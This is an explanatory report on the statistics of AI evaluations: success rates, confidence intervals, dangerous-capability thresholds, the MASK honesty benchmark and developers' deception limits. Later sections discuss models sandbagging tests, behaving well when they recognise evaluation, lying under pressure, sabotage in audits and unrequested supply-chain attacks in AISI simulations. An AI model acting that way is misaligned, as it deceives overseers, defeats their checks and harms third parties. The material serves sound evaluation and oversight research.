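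Consistency takes more care. Let p be an agent's success rate on one task. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is then p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when the agent always passes or always fails. Rabanser and colleagues want a score that doesn't simply reward high accuracy, so they use variance "normalized by the maximum possible variance at a given accuracy level". One formula that fits this description is

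outcome consistency = 1 − (average of p(1 − p) over all tasks) / (P(1 − P))

where P is the agent's average success rate across the tasks. System A from the earlier comparison, which solves each of ten tasks half the time, has a variance of 0.25 on every task. The maximum at 50% accuracy is also 0.25, so A scores zero. System B always solves five tasks and never solves the others, so its variance is zero on every task and it scores 1.

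The score depends on which maximum the variance is divided by. The formula in the second version of the preprint gave about the same score to every task with mixed results, whether the agent passed it once in five runs or four times. Dividing each task's variance by the maximum at that task's own success rate has this effect, because a pass-or-fail result with a given success rate has only one possible variance. In the current version, four readers are thanked for spotting a mistake in the earlier calculation.

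With a maximum based on overall accuracy, a task passed twice in five runs counts as less consistent than one passed once, because its variance is 0.24 instead of 0.16. One pass in five and four passes in five still contribute equally, as they should, because in both cases one run's result differs from the other four. Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether a system usually succeeds or usually fails, so it is only useful alongside the success rate.

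### Reliability lagged behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Each agent did each task five times under the same conditions. They then reworded the instructions, changed the format of data and tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After the agents finished, they also asked them how confident they were.

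Over those two years accuracy rose a great deal, but reliability rose only a little, improving moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled faults and changed formats well. Many were still sensitive to rewording, though the latest models had improved somewhat. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

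Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a plain-language account of an earlier version, gives outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The formula has since changed, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the general pattern. The researchers also say their argument might be wrong because the choice of measures is partly subjective, very high accuracy might make reliability irrelevant, and progress in reliability, though slower than progress in accuracy, may still be fast in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years, but the researchers expect each further tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last.

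A bigger limitation is that each benchmark had only one harness. Astra's score changed when its harness did, so the consistency of these agents may partly come from the software around them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

### A good employee and a good weapon

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures for people who want to deploy an agent, and they note that even then the right profile of scores depends on the job. The meaning of the scores changes more when the task is dangerous. System A has the worst possible outcome consistency and system B has the best, but A is more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Inconsistency helps that attacker because a task that failed once may succeed on another try.

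An agent that works well only with certain prompt wordings is less useful to customers, who shouldn't have to search for them, but a criminal needs to find an effective wording only once and can then reuse or sell it. If an agent succeeds on 5% of runs with most wordings and 60% with one of them, the success rate relevant to the threat is closer to 60% than to the average. Evaluators should therefore search for the most effective wording rather than average over several paraphrases.

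An agent that knows when it is likely to fail is safer in an office, because it can ask for help. The same ability would let an intruding agent give up before it triggers an alarm, or let an agent tell a novice which of ten protocols to trust. Low harm from failures also doesn't make an agent safe when its successes are harmful. Adding the scores together would therefore make little sense for a safety threshold, because some should raise the risk rating and others lower it, depending on the threat.

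The required levels of reliability differ too. *New Paper* estimates that autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering. The agent that exploited smart contracts made a small profit at a success rate of about 0.07%. So evidence that AI agents are too unreliable for most companies doesn't show that they are too unreliable for crime. That evidence is more relevant to an attack that allows only one attempt, in conditions the agent may never have encountered.

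### Whose success counts

For biological threats, the success rate of the person using the model can matter more than the model's own score. The best public evidence on users' success rates is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the randomised trial with 153 participants that CSIS cited.

The participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone over eight weeks on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers gave 76 of them internet access without AI, and 77 internet access plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five people (6.6%) did so with the internet alone and four (5.2%) with AI.

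Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks. The 5.2% is therefore the share of people who succeeded at least once at every task, which is closer to pass@k than to a success rate per attempt. It also depended on how success was graded. After the study, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original amount.

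The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI was 6.6%, the rate with it could be from under 2% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

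There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4 or so, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

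Novices may also be poor at getting good answers from a model. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, errors that a beginner is unlikely to spot. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

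The result applies to novices using mid-2025 models. Newer models, specialist biology tools or more training in using them could raise the success rate, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as a worst case. The real task could also be harder than the test, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some steps and never asked anyone to join the steps into a single workflow.

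The threshold should determine whose success an evaluator measures. If it concerns help for people without expertise, the relevant rate is how often those people succeed, and the model's exam results are only a proxy. If it concerns a model that can replace a scarce expert, the model's own answers matter more, particularly when a trained user can recognise the bad ones. If it concerns a cyberattack that the system carries out alone, the relevant rate is the system's own, since there is no user whose mistakes could lower it.

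### What a report has to disclose

Readers can't compare two success rates unless they know the conditions under which each was measured. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should publish about tests of chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies while developing it, and expect it could extend to other fields fairly easily.

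Under STREAM, a report should identify the exact model version, any safeguards active during the test, and the elicitation techniques used. It should also give the number of questions, the scoring method and how the evaluators checked it. McCaslin and colleagues mention a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. Such a change may well improve the test, but a reader who doesn't know about it would compare the score with results from the multiple-choice version.

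For results, STREAM asks for representative figures (such as the mean and maximum), the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. It also asks for a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why there is none, and a statement of which results would show that the dangerous ability is present or absent. To provide that statement, a developer would have to address reliability, for example by saying that it will treat the ability as present if the model succeeds on more than 20% of runs.

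STREAM's summary checklist has no separate entry for the computing budget or for how cheating is treated. A thorough account of elicitation and scoring would cover both, but the cases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that each needs its own entry. For agents, a report should also state the harness, the tools, the rule for ending a run, and whether the success rate is an average or the best of several tries.

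Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave them out of the public report and give them to an independent body such as AISI, which would contribute a statement to the report.

Results under alternative conditions are perhaps the most useful item on the list, since they show how much a verdict depends on the evaluator's choices. METR's three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are one example, and ARC Prize now does something similar by publishing clearly labelled scores from both harnesses. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could comply fully while using a harness that discards its model's memory, provided the report described the harness. Readers could then see why the score was low.

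## How many runs and tasks a verdict needs

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six successes in ten for a newer version of the model. If a developer had set a threshold at a 50% success rate, ten runs would be too few to establish that the older version was below it or that the newer one was above it.

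### What ten runs can show

A system with a true success rate of 50% has about a 17% chance of three or fewer successes in ten runs, and about a 38% chance of six or more. Both of AISI's results are therefore compatible with that rate.

A confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For three successes in ten runs, the usual exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives a range of about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the rate at which a system would get three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If runs are independent, intervals calculated this way include the true rate at least 95% of the time.

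| Successes | 95% interval | Position relative to a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | undecided |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | below |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | below |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | undecided |
| 60 of 100 | 49.7% to 69.7% | undecided, narrowly |

With ten runs, any result from two to eight successes is too uncertain to show whether the system's true success rate is above or below a 50% threshold. Halving the width of the confidence interval around that rate takes about four times as many runs.

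Ten runs of each version are also too few to show that the newer one is better. If the nine successes were spread at random across the 20 runs, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which the newer version completed in three of ten runs and the earlier version could not complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also describes the newer version as much stronger. Pooling the results as nine successes in 20 would therefore give a success rate that describes neither version.

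AISI gets more information from each run by counting the steps a model completes. The earlier version completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Step counts help rank models after only a few runs, but they don't show how often a model would finish the attack.

### Showing that an ability is absent

To find the highest success rate, p, that is still plausible after n failures, evaluators can look for the rate at which n independent runs would all fail only 5% of the time:

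(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If all n runs fail and n is large, the upper limit on the success rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the intervals above split it between two. After ten failures and no successes, a success rate of up to 26% is still plausible. After 100, the limit falls to about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

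Irregular reported a cost of $40 a run for its network challenge, so 299 runs would cost about $12,000. The agent that made a small profit from smart contracts succeeded in about 0.07% of runs, and ruling out a success rate that low would take about 4,300 failures in a row.

The same calculation works for very high reliability, with successes and failures swapped. To show that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time, evaluators need 299 successes without a failure, or 473 runs if they allow one failure. METR similarly estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon requires about 300 tasks in each range of task lengths.

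Evaluators may be unable to show that a system is under the limit even when it is. A system with a true success rate of 0.5% is below a limit of 1%, but it would succeed at least once in 299 runs about 78% of the time. Evaluators can't fix this by restarting the count after each success, because with enough restarts even a system with a rate above 1% will eventually fail 299 times in a row. They have to decide in advance how many runs to do and how many successes to allow.

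The 3/n limit also applies only to the setup that was tested. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can therefore establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a standard test. With a new harness, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. More runs with the first harness would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

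Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. In that case, 299 failures would be some evidence of what attackers could achieve. But this condition is hard to meet. Evaluators may well outperform amateurs, but they may not match a state, and if the model is published or stolen, attackers can use the same techniques as the evaluators.

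### More runs or more tasks

Running one task 299 times can show that a system almost never breaks into one particular network, but it shows very little about other networks. Suppose evaluators choose m tasks at random from a large pool, run each of them r times, and average the results. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is

variance = T/m + R/(mr)

T is the variance in success rates between tasks. R is the variance between runs of the same task, which is p(1 − p) averaged over the tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only R/(mr), while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

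At one extreme, system A solves every task half the time; at the other, system B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. If evaluators run ten tasks ten times each, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points for A and 31 for B. More runs of the same tasks would reduce A's margin but not B's. Evaluators who treated B's 100 runs as independent would wrongly report a margin of about 10 points.

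Many real results look more like B's. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes experiments in which a small, basic coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then tried those 83 tasks eight times each and succeeded in only 10 of 664 runs, leaving 76 tasks unsolved. Eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, because an agent that solves it one time in ten will fail eight runs in a row 43% of the time.

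AISI has only six narrow hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, so repeating them would add almost no information. If those six were a random sample of long hacking tasks, the result would be compatible with the model solving only 61% of such tasks. AISI accounts for the uncertainty from having so few tasks by redrawing both tasks and runs at random 1,000 times and recalculating the time horizon each time. If it had redrawn only the runs, the six long tasks would have contributed no uncertainty.

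The problem is worse for the simulated networks, because AISI has only two. The interval of 7% to 65% applies only to further runs against "The Last Ones" with the same budget and harness, not to small company networks in general. Two networks are too few to estimate how much success varies from one network to another.

Runs can also fail together because they share a cause. A broken tool can ruin a whole batch, and a model that recognises a test may fail every run on purpose. Statisticians adjust for shared causes by calculating an effective number of runs:

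effective runs = n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ)

Here b is the number of runs in a batch and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same batch. For 300 runs in batches of 30, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces the effective number of runs to about 77. If all 300 failed, the upper limit on the success rate would be roughly 4%, not 1%. Spreading runs over different days, servers and harnesses can reduce the correlation, but not if it comes from the model itself.

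### Success rates too low to observe

A system might complete a long operation once in 10,000 attempts. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 30,000 full runs, which is rarely affordable. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) explains both methods and tests them against measured success rates.

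In the milestone method, evaluators divide a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. They start some runs at the beginning of each stage, as though the agent had already completed the earlier ones, and multiply the stages' success rates. If an agent completes each of four stages 10% of the time, its estimated success rate for the whole task is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000. A few dozen runs per stage can be enough to roughly estimate each stage's success rate, whereas the same number of full runs would almost certainly all fail.

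Højmark and colleagues tried this on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, doing 100 full runs of each task and 100 runs of each stage. When they counted a full run as successful only if the agent got every stage right in the prescribed order, only one of the ten measured success rates fell outside the milestone estimate's 97.5% interval. When they judged full runs by the final answer alone, seven of the ten fell outside, and the method consistently underestimated the agents.

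The method underestimates because agents find routes other than the one the evaluator chose. Højmark and colleagues picked highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, and they expect the error to be larger in more complex work. An attack on a network can usually proceed in several ways, so it seems likely to have the same problem.

Phuong and colleagues designed their other method, expert best-of-N, for tasks where milestones are not enough. At each step, the model produces several possible continuations, which evaluators rank by how probable the model considers them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

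1 / (i(i + 1))

Choosing the first continuation multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the second by 1/6 and the third by 1/12. This makes the estimate too low even for a model that needs no help. If its first continuation were correct at all ten steps of a task, the estimate would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000, though the model might succeed almost every time on its own. Højmark and colleagues found in tests that these estimates were always too low and had little correlation with the measured success rates, and they consider the method unreliable for decisions about safety.

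*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the protection a record of nothing but failures gives against someone who keeps trying depends on how much progress each failure erases. The paper uses a result from Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If a model's success rate were the same at all four milestones, its 40 failures would still be consistent with a rate of up to about 8.8% per milestone, at 97.5% confidence.

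Suppose an attacker's model has the same limits, and each attempt is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, they need four successes in a row, and the record is enough to conclude that their overall chance of success stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If they keep each milestone they pass, they need only four successes in total, and the same conclusion holds for only ten attempts. An intruder whom defenders lock out after each mistake is closer to the first case, while one who keeps a stolen password after a failed step is closer to the second.

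The gap grows with the number of attempts. To keep the chance of success below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if progress is always lost and 16 million if it is always kept. Both figures assume that the milestones are the only route to success and that prepared starting points are no harder than the situations a system reaches by itself. Højmark and colleagues' findings cast doubt on both assumptions, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the runs do not test them.

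Multiplying the success rates for each stage of a task also gives the wrong answer if success at each stage depends on the same hidden cause. Suppose a system can complete both stages of a task on 10% of networks and neither stage on the rest. Multiplying the two 10% rates gives 1%, but the system will complete the whole task on 10% of networks.

Another way to estimate rare events is to extrapolate from less rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output, which for many prompts is very small but not zero. They take a sample of, say, 1,000 prompts, look at the ten with the highest probabilities, and fit a line showing how those extreme values grow with the number of prompts. They then extend the line to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 or 100,000 prompts.

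Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They regard underestimates as the more dangerous error because an underestimate falsely reassures developers. Their method underestimated the risk from the most dangerous prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

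A dangerous output can be likely over many prompts even when each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing usable instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. A model can therefore stay below a threshold set per prompt but cross one set for its whole period of use.

These forecasts are better evidence about how often a model's refusals will break down than about whether it could complete a long attack, which limits their use for thresholds on ability. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a specific output directly from the model, which takes much less compute than sampling repeatedly. This would not work for an operation that depends on thousands of actions and another computer's responses to them. The researchers also drew test prompts and later prompts from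 the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluation can wrongly class a system over the threshold as safe, or one under it as dangerous. With a limited number of runs, developers can make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

Developers who most want to avoid missed dangers should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold. They would treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval is below it. Those who most want to avoid false alarms should use the lower end, and treat the threshold as crossed only if the whole interval is above it. For a 50% threshold, the rules give these verdicts:

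| Result | Observed rate | Upper end of interval | Lower end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | not crossed | not crossed | not crossed |
| 3 of 10 | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| 6 of 10 | crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| 9 of 10 | crossed | crossed | crossed |

The two versions of Mythos Preview get the same verdict under either interval rule, although the newer one succeeded twice as often. Only the rule based on the observed rate gives them different verdicts, and it does not account for uncertainty.

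With only ten runs, both interval rules make many mistakes. If a system's true success rate is 70%, the lower-end rule misses the crossing about 85% of the time, because it requires at least nine successes. If the true rate is 30%, the upper-end rule raises a false alarm about 85% of the time, because it clears only systems with at most one success.

The rules also give developers opposite incentives. Under the lower-end rule, a developer that wants to release a model benefits from running few tests, because a wide interval will rarely be entirely above the threshold. Under the upper-end rule, a wide interval counts against the model, so the developer has a reason to run more tests. A developer that applies safeguards whenever it cannot rule out an ability is in effect following the upper-end rule. That rule seems the better default where a missed danger could be catastrophic and a false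 alarm would cause a delay, though it will be expensive when the threshold is a very low success rate.

Evaluators who miss a danger in one model may still find it in the next. Suppose each model in a series can complete a dangerous task 5% of the time, and evaluators give each model ten runs. They have a 40% chance of seeing a success from each model, so on average they will see their first success with the second or third model. With 60 runs per model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a success from the first model.

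Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this kind of delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They arrange tests along a scale of danger and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, k, the rate at which tests there detect a danger the system poses. If k is constant and a system is a distance x past the threshold, the probability that the tests have not yet detected the crossing is e^(−kx).

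In Bova and colleagues' main illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The more sensitive set of tests detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. Tests a quarter as sensitive take about 1.5 steps when they detect it, and miss it altogether just under 10% of the time. If evaluators have few tests for dangers above level 6, the less sensitive set misses the crossing 40% of the time. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only to illustrate the model, and they found it hard to infer sensitivities from real evaluations.

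If every test is above the threshold, though, evaluators can't see a system approaching it and have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near current ability and tests for more severe dangers. Their model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, so it always overestimates the benefit of more sensitivity.

They discuss how a developer facing a release deadline might dismiss the first sign of danger as a false alarm, then use the remaining time to justify that decision. A single success in 300 runs would be easy to dismiss this way, unless the developer had said beforehand how it would respond to one.

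## Why the definition is hardest for deceptive behaviour

The counting rules so far assume that a system tries equally hard in every run, but a system that can deceive its evaluators may not. It might fail a test on purpose, or behave well only because it has recognised the test, and evaluators couldn't detect either from the success rate alone. Evaluators also find it harder to agree on what to count. They can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but a false statement might be a deception, a mistake or role-play that the user asked for.

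### Three meanings of "consistently"

A threshold for deception could limit a system's ability to deceive, the frequency of its attempts, or the durability of its deceptions. Ability is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Frequency is how often the system tries when it is free not to, which makes it a propensity. Durability is the probability that a deception survives repeated checks over time and by different people.

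Suppose ten reviewers independently check what three systems say about their own behaviour:

| System | How often it tries to deceive | Fools one reviewer when it tries | Fools all ten when it tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% of opportunities | 99% | 90% |
| D | 60% of opportunities | 20% | practically 0% |
| E | 60% of opportunities | 90% | 35% |

If "consistently" means more than half the time, C and E exceed a limit on ability, D and E exceed a limit on frequency, and only C exceeds a limit on durability. A test that only counted lies would rank C as by far the safest, even though it is the only system whose deceptions usually last.

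The IDAIS red line forbids systems "able to" consistently mislead their designers or regulators, and the word "able" suggests that the line doesn't depend on how often a system misleads them. Naming two audiences may suggest that the deception has to hold up before both, which would make durability the test. But the drafters could equally have meant that attempts usually work, in which case E also crosses the line.

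Durability depends on the reviewers as well as the system. If all ten read the same incomplete log, a deception that gets past one of them will probably get past the others, and E's 35% could rise towards 90%. If they compare the accounts they received, they may spot contradictions, and the figure could fall well below 35%. A threshold for durability therefore has to specify who is checking, how often, and what they can see.

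### What MASK measures

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set one of the few numerical limits on deception. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was less than 1 in 2 on MASK. The name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate honesty from accuracy. They define lying as saying something that differs from what the speaker believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. A model that gives the wrong date because it learned the wrong date is therefore inaccurate but not dishonest.

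Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns a checkable fact. The model gets a prompt in which an honest answer would conflict with some other goal. In one example, it plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Evaluators also ask about the same fact three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers given without pressure are consistent, evaluators treat them as the model's belief. A second language model identifies the answer in each response, and a program counts the example as a lie if the answer given under pressure differs from the belief.

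Evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies, but they do count toward the total number of examples, so a low dishonesty rate is easier to reach than it sounds. A model could score 0% for dishonesty by evading every question. Grok 2 lied on 63% of examples and was explicitly honest on only about 14%, with the rest falling in between.

Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK as an example of an acceptable result. Judging the same results by this example and by xAI's limit leads to different verdicts. The last column assumes that Meta uses Ren and colleagues' honesty score, which is 100% minus the lie rate.

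| Model | Lie rate | xAI's limit (under 50%) | Meta's example (score of at least 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | fails | fails |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | fails | passes |
| o3-mini | 48.6% | passes | passes |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | passes | passes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | passes | passes |

If Meta instead means the share of explicitly honest answers, its standard is much stricter. Ren and colleagues show that share for some models, and it is no higher than 46% for any of them.

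o3-mini's pass is also less secure than it looks. With 1,500 examples, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 2.5 percentage points, so its true rate could be slightly over half. The automated scoring adds more uncertainty. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts on lying agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

xAI's rule limits how often a model lies when it has an incentive to, not how well it lies. Nobody has to believe in the mammoths for the answer to count against the model. The rule doesn't limit durability either, because each example ends after a single statement and the model never has to defend it. xAI itself lists MASK among its tests for "concerning propensities". Ren and colleagues treat dishonesty as a propensity too, and they found that it doesn't simply decline as models improve. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing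 power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

### What a number that outsiders can check is worth

Critics of xAI's rule argue that it has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. MASK mostly tests whether a model will put its instructions ahead of the truth, for example when an employer wants a flattering answer. The catastrophic scenario involves a model with aims of its own that behaves honestly so that people will trust and deploy it. Such a model would have good reason to answer truthfully on MASK, so it would get a low dishonesty rate, as would a model that really is honest.

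They also object that 50% is far too high for any rate that does matter, and that training a model to do well on MASK would make its score a poorer guide to its honesty elsewhere. Models may also suspect a test when, for instance, a prompt tells them they work at a zoo. xAI acknowledged a version of this problem, writing that a system able to recognise a test environment may change its behaviour, intentionally or not.

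The critics seem right that passing this test is very weak evidence of safety, but a published number has an advantage over a word like "consistently" because people outside the company can see when a model exceeds it. About a week after publishing the rule, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on its model card. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may have been a reasonable judgement about the risk, but the rule had no exception for either case. If the rule had only required models not to be "consistently dishonest", xAI could have argued that the release complied.

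Outsiders can run the 1,000 public examples, and Ren and colleagues keep another 500 private to detect models that have been fitted to the public ones. It may still be difficult to check a developer's result exactly if the developer has modified the dataset. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27%, down from 43% for Grok 4, on a modified version. It gives no figure for the mode in which several copies of Grok work together, because MASK changes the standing instructions that those copies rely on. The rate was therefore measured in only one of the model's two modes, although the limit applies to "the model".

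xAI suggests that the improvement may have come from better instruction-following. If so, a fall in the dishonesty rate is partly evidence that the model has become more obedient, and an obedient model might lie more under an operator who wanted it to.

The limit was still in force in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, drops it. The new document does not mention MASK and contains no dishonesty rate or other numerical threshold. It also drops the earlier limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions, which was fewer than 1 in 20.

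xAI now says that it reviews risk tiers, adds safety margins and reaches "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It still says that it trains models against deception, but it doesn't publish the tiers or explain why it removed the figure. Weighing all the evidence could lead to better decisions than a 50% limit on one weak test. But an outsider could no longer point to a released model and show that it had broken the rule.

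The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses two thresholds instead of one. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing the red line calls for suspending development or deployment. When the laboratory tested models for strategic deception and scheming, most stayed below the yellow line, some reasoning models crossed it, and none reached the red line.

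xAI's rule had a single cut-off for deployment, so a model at 49% and a model at 5% got the same verdict. Having two lines also makes it possible to limit a different quantity at each. Frequent lying under pressure would be a sensible reason for a warning, since it is cheap to measure and nobody need claim that it is catastrophic. Durable deception of overseers would be a better reason to stop development. Unfortunately, durable deception is also much harder to observe, so a developer might pass the warning level and then have no good test for the level at which it must stop.

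### When the system can affect its own score

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Suppose a system would succeed in a fraction *a* of runs if it always tried, but fails on purpose in a fraction *u* of runs, whatever the task. The success rate that evaluators see is

observed success rate = a(1 − u)

If a system succeeds with probability *a* when it tries and holds back with probability *u*, its overall success rate is a(1 − u). Three successes in ten runs fit a system with *a* = 0.3 that always tries, but also one with *a* = 1 that held back in seven runs. More runs would estimate the product more precisely but would not separate *a* from *u*. Similarly, 299 failures in a row are good evidence that a(1 − u) is below 1%, but they limit *a* only if evaluators have another reason to think *u* is small.

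Tests of propensity have the opposite problem, because there a system looks safer by behaving well. Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is being tested. If a system recognises a fraction *w* of tests and never misbehaves in those, then

observed rate of misbehaviour = q(1 − w)

where *q* is the rate when it doesn't recognise a test. During an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a model misbehaved in 10% of the tests it didn't recognise, and in none of the others, that rise would lower its observed rate from 9.8% to 7.9%. Its developer would see an improvement of about a fifth when nothing had changed in the behaviour that matters.

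The correction is small when *w* is small, but nobody knows how large *w* is. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned being evaluated in 9% of its automated audits, and noted that the model might also recognise tests without mentioning them. In audits of sabotage, the model acted against xAI in 4% of scenarios. If it recognised 9% of those scenarios as tests, the rate in the rest would be at most 4.4%. If it recognised 90%, mostly without mentioning it, the rate could be 40%.

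Awareness of being tested can make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a game may do things it would not do to a real company, so the test overstates the danger. Evaluators who find evidence of awareness know the result is less reliable, but not in which direction to correct it.

Some results depend on both ability and inclination. In September 2026, AISI reported on simulations in which models had the opportunity to attack targets outside their assigned task. One type was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's classifiers for blocking dangerous hacking were switched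 off for Astra.

A model completes such an attack only if it attempts it and succeeds, so each figure is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate per attempt. We can't tell from the completion rates alone whether the models differ in ability or inclination. The difference would be entirely due to ability if both models made an attempt in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. If both succeeded whenever they tried, it would be entirely due to inclination.

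A high completion rate is still informative about both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed, because the rate is the product of these two probabilities and can't be larger than either. Under AISI's conditions, Astra must have attempted the attack in at least 29.2% of runs and succeeded in at least 29.2% of its attempts. Sol's 6.3% gives much weaker limits, so Sol could be a model that nearly always tries and usually fails, or a very capable one that seldom tries.

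Evaluators could separate a model's inclination to attack from its ability by also counting failed attempts, and by running the same simulation with explicit instructions to attack. The difference affects what a developer does next, because better training might reduce the inclination, while a model that tries constantly and fails may become dangerous with its next increase in ability. When OpenAI reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the concern was whether the model reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

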